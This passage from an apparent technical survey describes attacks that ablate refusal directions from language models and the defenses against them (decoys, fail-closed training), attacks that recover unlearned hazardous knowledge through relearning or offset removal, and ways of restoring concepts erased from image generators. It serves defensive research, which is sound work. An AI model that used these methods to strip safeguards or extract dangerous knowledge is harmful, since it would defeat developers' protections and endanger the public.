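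Suppose refusal contributes (2, 0) to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the decoy contributes (0, 20). The attacker's estimate of the refusal direction is then (2, 20), which lies almost entirely along the decoy. Ablating that direction from a refusal signal of (2, 0) leaves about (1.98, −0.20), so nearly all of the signal survives.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version. Let $C$ hold the differences between harmful and harmless activations, and let $\Pi_{\mathcal R}$ project onto the directions that cause refusal. If the attacker ablates the $k$ strongest directions in $C$, with $\Pi_k$ the projection onto them, then

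$$\|\Pi_{\mathcal R}\Pi_k\| \le \frac{\|\Pi_{\mathcal R}C\|}{\sigma_k(C)}.$$

The left side measures the overlap between what the attacker removes and what causes refusal. It ranges from 0, when there is no overlap, to 1, when they share a direction. The numerator is the refusal signal in the differences, and $\sigma_k(C)$ is the strength of the weakest direction the attacker picks. In the example, the bound is $2/\sqrt{404}$, or about 0.10.

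A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. If the same vector, (2, 20), contains both refusal and the decoy, ablating its direction removes both. The decoy helps only where the model writes refusal separately, for example in a later layer, after the ablation has removed the decoy. This may be one reason the decoy's position matters. On Qwen3 8B, one form of ablation succeeded 80% of the time with decoys inside the layers that produce refusal, and 35% of the time with decoys before those layers.

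The defender can use several decoys against an attacker who removes several directions, but must divide the available strength among them. With a total strength of $B$, $k$ perpendicular decoys can each have a strength of at most $B/\sqrt{k}$, so four decoys sharing a strength of 20 get 10 each. Tests on Llama 3 8B showed the drawback more clearly than the benefit. Going from one decoy to four raised the success rate of a one-direction attack from 10% to 27%, but lowered the success rate of a sixteen-direction attack only from 5% to 2%.

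Decoys cut the average success rate of attacks that relied on a single estimate of the refusal direction from 85.1% to 1.8% on Llama 3 8B, and kept it below 10% in all six model families in the main tests. One run of the defense took about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with one to fifteen hours for defenses that retrain the model. Random decoys left attack success at 72.3%, so the defender has to optimise them. Simply rotating the refusal signal to another direction left it at 68%, because the attacker can find the new direction in the same way as the old one.

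The attack succeeded much more often when the attacker kept re-estimating the refusal direction on the defended model. Muhamed and colleagues allowed up to eight estimates, each made with the earlier ablations in place, and scored the model's conversation quality from 1 to 10. RepBend, in the table, is a trained defense that extends circuit breakers by reshaping the representations of harmful text.

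| Defense on Llama 3 8B | Attack success, first estimate | Highest attack success | Conversation score, before attack → at highest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 7.89 → 7.47 |
| RepBend | 4% | 58% | 7.69 → 6.62 |
| ReFAT | 3% | 60% | 7.37 → 3.46 |
| Decoys | 0% | 65% | 7.67 → 6.17 |
| Decoys, separately tuned | 0% | 75% | 7.60 → 2.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 75% | 7.73 → 7.11 |

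Every defense looked strong after one estimate but had failed by the eighth. ReFAT kept attack success at or below 9% for the first six estimates, but its conversation score had already fallen to 2.46 after the first, so part of its apparent robustness came from poor answers. The defenses did make attacks harder. Without a defense, the attacker needed one estimate and lost little response quality. With the first set of decoys, the attacker needed five estimates to reach 65% success, and quality fell by 1.5 points.

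### Fail-closed alignment

Decoys and ReFAT protect the model's existing refusal mechanism, whereas Coalson and Hong train the model to build new mechanisms. Their method resembles the INLP loop, except that the model relearns refusal after each deletion, so the loop adds redundancy instead of removing it.

Each round $k$ has three steps:

1. Find a direction $r_k$ that strongly controls refusal in the current model. The search starts from the difference between average harmful and harmless activations and improves the direction by gradient descent. It accepts only directions that aren't combinations of earlier ones.
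2. Build an operator that removes all the directions found so far. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the operator is $M_k(h) = h - Q_kQ_k^\top h$.
3. Apply $M_k$ at every layer and token while training the model to refuse harmful requests.

If $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model and $f_\theta$ the one in training, the third step minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x;\, M_k)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{harmless}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(f_{\theta_0}\,\|\,f_\theta)\big].$$

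The first term rewards the refusal $y$ while the known directions are ablated. The second term, computed without ablation, keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments.

The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 4,500 ordinary ones and 200 harmless ones that look harmful. The original model wrote nearly all the target answers, because answers in another model's style gave worse results. After ten rounds, Coalson and Hong chose the checkpoint that best resisted attacks on 50 separate prompts. The finished model runs without ablation, so all the mechanisms it has learned are available at once.

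Each round of training has to ablate all the earlier directions together. Suppose a model first represents refusal along one direction, and training with that direction ablated makes it use a second. If the next round ablates only the second, the model can go back to the first instead of learning a third.

Coalson and Hong tested this on Llama 3 8B by training another copy in which they ablated only the newest direction each round. In each version, five of the ten directions could cause refusal, since adding any one of them to the activations of harmless requests pushed compliance below 80%. Ablating all ten together raised attack success from 0% to 97% in the copy, but only to 1% in the model trained with cumulative ablation. The copy had many refusal directions but no redundancy among them, as in the (2, 1) example.

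Training this way also protected against attacks that change only the prompt. The table averages attack success over six jailbreaks and five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the jailbreaks adapted their prompts to each defended model, while the others used fixed templates or rewrote requests without using that model.

| Training | Attack success | Compliance with harmless requests | Conversation score |
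|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 95.4% | 6.6 |
| Fail-closed | 1.64% | 88.5% | 6.3 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.08% | 77.6% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.25% | 76.9% | 5.8 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4.53% | 70.5% | 5.6 |
| Recovery training | 11.11% | 77.8% | 4.9 |

The difference of 0.44 percentage points between fail-closed training and latent adversarial training is just short of statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and latent training did better on two of the five models. The stronger case for fail-closed training is that the model complied with 11 percentage points more of the harmless requests. It also needed about two passes through the model per update, compared with eleven for latent training.

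Some attacks succeeded much more often than the averages suggest. The jailbreak that scrambles word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3 8B had the lowest average jailbreak success of the five models and still refused after ten directions were removed, but it complied between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time when the attacker supplied the first words of a compliant answer. The same attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

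Removing individual neurons also became less effective. In three of the four original models, an attacker could reach 85% success with less than an 8% drop in accuracy on ordinary tasks. After fail-closed training, reaching that success rate lowered accuracy by about 19%. The added redundancy therefore wasn't limited to the directions used in training.

### New directions and inactive ones

The 1% result comes from a static test, because the attacker removes exactly the ten directions that the model learned to do without. An adaptive attacker would look for another direction. In their appendix, Coalson and Hong ablate one direction at a time, estimated either from average activations or by gradient search. Their description implies, but doesn't state, that they estimated these directions on the finished models. Each cell gives attack success first for the averaged direction, then for the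 searched one.

| Model | Undefended | DeepRefusal | Latent adversarial training | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% / 63.5% | 1.0% / 2.5% | 7.0% / 3.0% | 1.5% / 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% / 93.0% | 16.0% / 37.5% | 51.5% / 23.5% | 0.0% / 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% / 93.0% | 0.0% / 22.0% | 56.5% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% / 44.0% | 9.0% / 6.5% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

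The fail-closed models did best overall, with an average attack success of 2.5%. But on Llama 3 8B, an attack using a single new direction succeeded 17% of the time, while removing all ten training directions succeeded 1% of the time. The attacker had evidently found a direction that the training directions didn't cover. Training with perturbed embeddings limited the same attack's success rate on this model to 13.5%.

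Coalson and Hong didn't test an attacker who estimates a direction, ablates it and then estimates the next. Muhamed and colleagues ran that attack, but not on fail-closed models or DeepRefusal. Fail-closed training imitates this kind of attacker more closely than the other defenses do, so it may resist the attack longer. Still, it's unclear whether ten rounds of training can withstand eight rounds of new estimates. ReFAT's rise from 3% to 60% is a reason not to rely on the first estimate alone.

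Another doubt about the ten-direction test is that only the first five training directions were active on harmful prompts in Llama 3 8B. Their average cosine similarities to the activations were 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful prompts and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. Directions six to ten had similarities close to zero, so ablating them removes almost nothing. The test is therefore closer to a test of five active directions.

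Something other than these directions must then sustain refusal after the ablation. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds led the model to encode refusal in nonlinear patterns, which a search for directions can't capture. If so, the change in encoding helped the defender. Alternatively, the model may already have been able to withstand the loss of any single direction by the sixth round, so the search found only weak ones. In either case, we can't infer how many features carry refusal from the number of rounds, just as we can't infer how many directions encode gender from the number of INLP rounds.

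The first five directions also help explain the resistance to jailbreaks. One attack weakened all five by only 10–15%. Two other attacks weakened the first two directions by 53–58% but the next three by only 25–45%. None of these attacks shut off all five, and the remaining signal was usually enough for the model to refuse.

### Varied openings and stable rank

Labunets, writing in August 2026, asks why refusal becomes so concentrated in the first place and finds part of the answer in the training data. Many refusals begin with the same word, such as "I". In a simplified model of training, the loss on the first token changes the final-layer activation $h$ in the direction

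$$w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k,$$

where $w_r$ is the output vector for the correct first token $r$, and the sum averages the output vectors of all tokens, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities $p_k$. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example pushes towards the same $w_r$. Different openings push in different directions.

Labunets measures the spread of these changes with *stable rank*. For a matrix $A$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give its strength along successive perpendicular directions,

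$$\mathrm{sr}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank is 1 when all the strength lies along one direction and 4 when it is divided equally among four. Unequal strengths give values in between. For example, strengths of 3 and 1 give $(9+1)/9$, or about 1.11, because the second direction adds little.

The openings of the training refusals can be represented as a matrix with one row per refusal, which has a 1 in the column for the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. The squared singular values of this matrix are the numbers of refusals that start with each token. Stable rank is their sum, which is the total number of refusals, divided by the largest of them, so it equals one divided by the share of refusals with the most common opening. If 60 of 80 refusals start with "I" and 20 with "Sorry", the stable rank is 1.33. With sixteen equally common openings, it is 16.

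More varied openings don't necessarily produce a more varied refusal signal, because the model's predictions and layers transform the training signal. Labunets tested the connection in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, representing the refusal signal as a matrix in which each row is the activation on a harmful prompt minus the average activation on harmless prompts. The matrix's stable rank was only about 1 to 3 across ordinary sets of harmful prompts.

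In one experiment, Labunets left the model unchanged and selected groups of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals in the dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings. Groups with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction affected them less. However, the groups could also have differed in topic, which might itself have spread the signal.

Labunets avoided this problem in another experiment by keeping the prompts the same. Copies of the model were trained to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, until each copy refused about 60% of the questions. More varied openings again produced a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusals after ablation. This is evidence that varied openings cause these differences, though only from one small model and a few prompts. The attacks also removed just one direction, which Labunets estimated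 from the same prompts used to measure success.

Stable rank is useful because researchers can measure it before an attack, but it doesn't establish redundancy because it shows how the signal is distributed, not which parts the model needs. For example, in OLMo's published training stages, a working refusal direction appeared with supervised training on example answers. Later stages largely preserved both the direction and the stable rank, but ablation suppressed more refusals in those versions. Labunets concludes that varied openings can make refusal harder to remove but are unlikely to be a complete defense.

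### Newer models compared with older ones

If developers have adopted such defenses, or now write more varied refusals for other reasons, refusal should be harder to remove from newer models. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer releases, two from Qwen and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. Young ran the same search for an effective edit on each model, limiting how much the edit could change its behaviour on harmless prompts. An automatic judge then counted the remaining refusals on 972 harmful prompts.

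The refusal remaining after direction-based removal ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher in the newer models than in their predecessors. Only the increase for OLMo was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. For Gemma, the increase came from a set of prompts about malicious code, and the result reversed on the public test sets.

Young also tested an attack that adjusts weight matrices without estimating a refusal direction. The newer models kept between 26 points less and 34 points more refusal than their older versions after this attack. Relative to their older versions, Gemma and OLMo resisted it less than they resisted direction-based removal, while Qwen resisted it more. Young ran this attack only once on each model, and some comparisons changed when Young allowed larger changes to the model's other behaviour.

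Greater resistance may have causes other than refusal being spread over more directions. A newer model may refuse more often even before the edit, or its later layers may partly undo the edit. In both old and new Gemma and OLMo models, a normalisation step also restores part of an ablated direction to the activations. Young gave every model the same search budget, so an attacker who searched for longer might remove more of the remaining refusal.

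## Unlearned knowledge and its recovery

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gains little if the model contains no dangerous knowledge. Developers use *unlearning* to train a finished model to lose chosen knowledge. As in concept erasure, the goal is to remove a signal, but the knowledge is stored in the model's weights as well as appearing in its activations. An attacker who has the weights can therefore try to recover the knowledge with a brief round of fine-tuning, called a *relearning attack*. One widely studied unlearning method lowered test scores almost to the level of guessing, but fine-tuning on ten examples with no hazardous content undid most of its effect.

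### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information or a step towards it, so that publishing them doesn't help an attacker.

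The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), acts on the activations at one chosen layer. It needs a *forget set* of text about the hazardous subject and a *retain set* of ordinary text. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E_{x \in \text{forget}}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb E_{x \in \text{retain}}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\|^2\Big].$$

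Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ is the activation in the original model. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training, and $c$ sets the target's length. The first term pushes the activations on every hazardous text towards the same long vector. The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Li and colleagues used research papers and code repositories as forget sets and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They updated the weights of only three layers.

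| Model | Biology, before → after | Cybersecurity, before → after | General knowledge (MMLU), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three earlier methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. The one that removed the most biology knowledge left biology accuracy at 43.8% and cut general-knowledge accuracy to 51.2%. RMU lowered the average MMLU score only slightly, but scores in the neighbouring subjects of introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, although that knowledge is mostly harmless.

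The direction of the target vector matters less than its length. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, trained Zephyr to add a long vector to its original activations on hazardous text. A random vector lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 54.4% to 25.6%. A vector associated with truthful answers lowered it to 28.2% and also raised the model's scores on a test of truthfulness. Training the model to remove the activations' component along a random direction only lowered accuracy to 50.2%. RMU therefore seems to work by overwhelming the existing signal, unlike the erasure methods described earlier, which remove a signal.

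The first robustness tests were encouraging. Linear probes trained on the unlearned models did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. A search for adversarial strings took fewer than 50 steps to extract an answer from the original Yi model, but still produced gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps. Li and colleagues tried only one prompt from each subject, though, and they conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it edits so few layers. They had designed RMU for models that a company hosts, where the company can let customers fine-tune a model and then apply unlearning again before anyone uses the result, which a developer who publishes the weights can't do.

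### What attackers recovered

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared the activations of the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr. On hazardous prompts, the norm of the unlearned model's activations rose sharply at the layer RMU had targeted. When they projected out the direction in which the activations had shifted, the model wrote coherent text again and regained about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. They attributed the rest of the gap to a deeper kind of unlearning.

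A stronger attack recovered the rest of the lost accuracy in biology. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) estimated the offset separately for each layer and removed it. This raised accuracy from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model in their tests. The knowledge that Arditi and Chughtai failed to recover was therefore still in the model.

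An offset can hide information without deleting it. Suppose a layer represents two questions as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and unlearning adds (0, 50) to both. Transformers usually rescale a vector to a standard size before using it. If that size is 1, the questions end up at about (0.02, 1) and (−0.02, 1), so close together that later layers treat them almost alike. Setting the second number to zero and rescaling again restores (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If unlearning had instead moved both questions to exactly (0, 50), removing the offset would leave both at (0, 0), indistinguishable. RMU's first loss term would reach zero only in this second case. The recovered accuracy suggests that training ended well before that point and left the differences between questions largely intact.

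The example also helps explain why the probes found so little. In the original Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues could not read off correct answers until around layer 19, and RMU adds its offset earlier, at around layer 8. The offset probably keeps later layers from looking up the answer, which would leave no answer in the activations for a probe to find. The facts remain in the weights and become usable again once the offset is gone, so a guarded representation doesn't imply that the model has lost the knowledge.

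Relearning was almost as effective as removing the offset. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions for RMU, negative preference optimization (NPO) and refusal training. NPO trains the model to make hazardous answers less likely. The refusal training used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for teaching a model which of two answers to prefer.

| Biology accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
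|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Offset removed | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The retain-set examples contained none of the hazardous knowledge, so the model can't have learned the answers from them. Training on ten of them restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. Training on 1,000 completely undid the effects of all three methods, so by this measure unlearning was no more permanent than training the model to refuse.

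NPO resisted small attacks best, and Łucki and colleagues found signs that it removes knowledge more deeply. But it lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%, so some of NPO's resistance may have come from broad damage to the model.

The main version of the offset-removal attack compares the unlearned model with the original, but anyone who has the original already has the knowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where the knowledge was than about what a typical attacker could do. Fine-tuning doesn't need the original model, so it is the more realistic threat to a published unlearned model.

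Attacks that fine-tune the model on hazardous text are hard to interpret for a different reason: they may teach the model new facts as well as recover old ones. Deeb and Roger proposed a test in 2024 that separates the two. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on 80% of them, and measure its accuracy on the remaining 20%. They choose the two parts so that facts in one reveal as little as possible about facts in the other. If the remaining facts come back, they must have survived in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading methods in this test.

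Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three levels of success in unlearning. A model may stop expressing the knowledge, its internal representation of the knowledge may weaken, or it may become equivalent to a model that never trained on the data. They argue that only the last is an adequate defense for hazardous knowledge, and find that none of the three families of methods they reviewed achieves it.

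### Training for resistance to relearning

Defenders responded by including the relearning attack in training. The general form of *tamper-resistant training* is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_A\big[L_{\text{forget}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack has fine-tuned them. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the attacked model still lacks the knowledge, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the unattacked model keeps its other abilities. The idea resembles latent adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the activations. It also has a similar weakness, because the attacks in training cover only some of those an attacker could choose. Łucki and colleagues note that TAR, a method of this kind from 2024, prevents some fine-tuning attacks and has no effect on others.

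Another defense looks for a *flat minimum*, a setting of the weights around which the loss changes little. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this by minimising

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon),$$

the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. A short relearning attack moves the weights only a little, so the model should still lack the knowledge afterwards. A longer attack can move them out of the flat region.

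Xiao and colleagues tested SAM with several unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using Deeb and Roger's split. Adding SAM to *gradient ascent*, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, made no useful difference in cybersecurity. The score after relearning was 57.7% with SAM and 57.0% without it, about the same as the original model's 57.6%. SAM helped more with *MLP breaking*, which makes the outputs of a model's MLP blocks perpendicular to their original values. SAM lowered that method's score after relearning from 55.8% to 47.4%.

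A developer can also discard the old weights. In *distillation*, a new network starts from random weights and learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The new network has little from which to learn hazardous knowledge that the existing model no longer expresses, so it would be enough for unlearning to suppress that knowledge without removing it from the old weights. The unlearned Zephyr still scored 31.2% in biology, above the 25% expected from guessing, so its outputs might pass on a small part of that knowledge. Distillation also takes far more computation than a short round of unlearning, because the new network has to learn everything else again.

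A fourth defense reuses the gradient-reversal adversary from the early work on encoders. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) attaches one to a language model's final layer, where it is trained to distinguish toxic from harmless continuations of a prompt at each token. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original's. Sepahvand and colleagues tested the method against relearning, offset removal and adversarial prompts, and report that it was more robust than earlier methods, including RMU and circuit breakers. They used GPT-2 and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and toxic language is more a habit than a body of facts, so it's unclear whether the method would remove technical knowledge from a larger model.

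### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why relearning is so fast. They split the activations on the forget set into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. The first few, the *dominant components*, account for most of the variation and tend to carry features that many texts share, such as a common topic. The activations vary little along the many remaining directions, the *minor components*, which more often carry details of individual texts.

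In their measurements, unlearning changed activations mainly along the dominant components. Relearning then reversed much of that change, often more than 90% of it, but reversed changes along minor components much less. Using a linear approximation of training, they derive the share of the change that $T$ steps of relearning undo along component $k$:

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has variance 4, a minor one has variance 0.04, and the attack is long enough that $cT = 1$. Relearning then reverses 98% of the change along the dominant component and 4% along the minor one. The attacker would need a hundred times as many steps to reverse 98% of the change along the minor component.

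This formula alone implies only a delay, but Xiao and colleagues give a reason why a longer attack may also fail. Details along the minor components differ from text to text, so the updates from different training examples mostly cancel. As a result, training on some of the lost facts does little to restore the others.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) directs forgetting towards the minor components of the activations. Before computing the unlearning loss, it removes from each activation the directions of the average activation and the strongest dominant components, so the loss falls mostly through changes along the minor components. This projection applies only inside the loss, and the finished model runs without it.

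The next table shows scores on Deeb and Roger's test. Each score is the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer. CIR is an earlier defense that filters dominant components out of the weight updates instead of the loss.

| Training | Cybersecurity, before → after relearning | Biology, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
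| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% in cybersecurity and 64.0% in biology. MCU alone barely protected RMU, perhaps because RMU still pushes every hazardous text towards one common vector, a shared change that relearning easily reverses. Most of the protection in the last row comes from CIR, with a smaller amount from MCU. General knowledge hardly changed, staying at or above 64.5% compared with 65.1% originally.

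Xiao and colleagues describe the benefit of SAM as limited and inconsistent. It varied across settings, but in cybersecurity the attacker could recover less after CIR with SAM than after CIR with MCU. The case for MCU over flat minima is therefore weaker than their summary suggests.

There is better evidence that the choice of components matters. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions from the cybersecurity loss instead of the dominant ones, the score after relearning was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone. They also compared versions with and without MCU that had forgotten roughly equally well before the attack. MCU lowered the score after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology.

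Because the defense acts on representations, Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who targets the representations. This attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned model until its activations on 80% of the forget set match the original's. The scores are again for the other 20%.

| Training | Cybersecurity, before → after attack | Biology, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|
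| Gradient ascent | 25.2% → 58.6% | 35.1% → 64.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 19.1% → 35.8% | 20.5% → 31.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.8% → 28.7% | 23.9% → 28.0% |

Gradient ascent lost all its effect, while MCU limited recovery to about three or four percentage points. Xiao and colleagues call this attack a strictly stronger threat than ordinary relearning, but in cybersecurity it recovered less from the model with MCU (28.7%, compared with 31.6% for ordinary relearning). One likely reason is that the attack minimises the average squared difference between activations, which comes mostly from the dominant components, so it does little to alter the minor components where MCU makes its changes. The test shows that matching activations as a whole doesn't defeat MCU, but it is weaker evidence about attacks designed around minor components.

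### Leaving the knowledge out of training

All these methods start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. A developer can instead filter that material out of the *pretraining data*, the large body of text from which a model first learns. A perfectly filtered model would meet the strictest definition of forgetting, because that definition compares an unlearned model with one that never saw the data. In Deeb and Roger's test, such a model should recover almost nothing about the held-out facts, because its weights would not contain them.

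In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text over 10,000 steps. Their resistance was more than ten times that of the post-training defenses in the comparison, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The contrast with RMU is large, although the models and tests differ. Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples can bring back knowledge that is still in the weights, but an attacker facing a filtered model has to supply the knowledge and pay for the training.

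Filtering also has drawbacks. The developer must decide what is hazardous before training begins, and can't correct a mistake without training again. A filter may also miss some documents, and a fact that appears in many places is more likely to get through. Much of the hazardous material is also useful to people who work on vaccines or computer security. Li and colleagues suggest offering an unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved researchers. Unlearning gives a developer both models from a single round of pretraining, whereas a developer who filters would need another model, trained on the missing text, for the researchers.

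Even when hazardous knowledge is absent from a model, an attacker can add it by fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 objection to filtering. This takes more resources than extracting knowledge the model already has. It also requires the right documents, which rules out attackers who hoped to get the information from the model itself. Someone who already has the documents may not need to fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in the results of a search tool.

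## Erasing concepts from image generators

Developers also remove knowledge, such as the style of an artist who objects to imitation, from text-to-image models. Retraining on filtered pictures is expensive, so they usually edit the finished model until it no longer draws the concept on request. As with unlearning in language models, the edit may hide the knowledge without deleting it. Attackers have brought back erased styles and objects using reworded prompts, vectors that correspond to no real word, and noise computed from a picture.

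### From a prompt to an image

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of this research, starts with random noise and removes it step by step. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings. A second network, the U-Net, receives these embeddings together with the noisy image in compressed form, called a *latent*, and predicts the noise in it. The program removes some of that noise and repeats the process, often 50 times, before a decoder turns the final latent into a picture. At each step $t$, the U-Net makes one prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon(z_t, c)$, and one with an empty prompt, $\epsilon(z_t)$. The program then exaggerates the difference:

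$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The text affects the image through cross-attention layers. In each layer, a matrix $W_k$ turns a text embedding into a key, and a matrix $W_v$ turns it into a value. The key determines which parts of the image respond to the embedding, and the value determines what the embedding adds to those parts.

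Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a fine-tuning method from 2023, reverses this guidance. When the prompt names the concept, ESD trains the model to predict $\epsilon(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)]$, where the original model computes both $\epsilon(z_t)$ and $\epsilon(z_t, c)$. With $\eta = 1$, if the original model predicts 1 without a prompt and 3 with "Van Gogh", the new model learns to predict −1.

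Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from the same year, changes only the key and value matrices. It chooses a replacement embedding $c^*$, such as that of an empty prompt, and looks for a matrix $W$ that maps the concept's embedding $c$ to the old matrix's output for $c^*$. Extra terms keep $W$ close to the old matrix and preserve the old outputs for other chosen concepts. Like LEACE, UCE has a closed-form solution. It takes about a second, compared with about an hour for ESD.

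### Learned embeddings bring the concept back

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, attacked seven erasure methods. Their attacker has the erased model's weights and some example pictures of the concept, but may not change the weights. The attack uses *textual inversion*, which learns an embedding $v$ for a made-up word:

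$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb E\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v, t)\|^2.$$

The attacker adds known noise $\epsilon$ to an example picture, has the erased model predict that noise with the embedding $v$ as the prompt, and adjusts $v$ to reduce the error. The attacker then uses the finished embedding in a prompt in place of the concept's name.

The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over ten objects. The unedited model scored 77.9%.

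| Erasure method | Prompt names the object | Prompt uses the learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% |

The last two methods leave the model's weights unchanged and steer each denoising step away from the concept. Standard textual inversion failed against them, so Pham and colleagues changed the attack's objective to cancel the steering. These two methods turned out to be the weakest, although testing only the standard attack would have made them look the strongest.

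Attackers could also recover erased art styles. When people rated the images' similarity to an artist's real work on a five-point scale, the erased models averaged 1.31 without an attack and 3.7 when the attacker used a learned embedding.

These results could mean the embedding had taught the model something new. To check, Pham and colleagues trained one model on all the handwritten digits and another on the same data with one digit left out. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. An embedding learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased also produced that style in the original model. The erased models had therefore kept the ability to draw these concepts and mainly lost the connection to their names.

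Pham and colleagues say that their attack can fully circumvent all seven methods, but their results include exceptions. After Forget-Me-Not, the classifier never recognised a church or an English springer in the attacker's images. After Selective Amnesia, it recognised a chain saw in only 2% of them. The erasure may have been more thorough in these cases, or the attacker's search may have failed.

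### Defenses that repeat the attack

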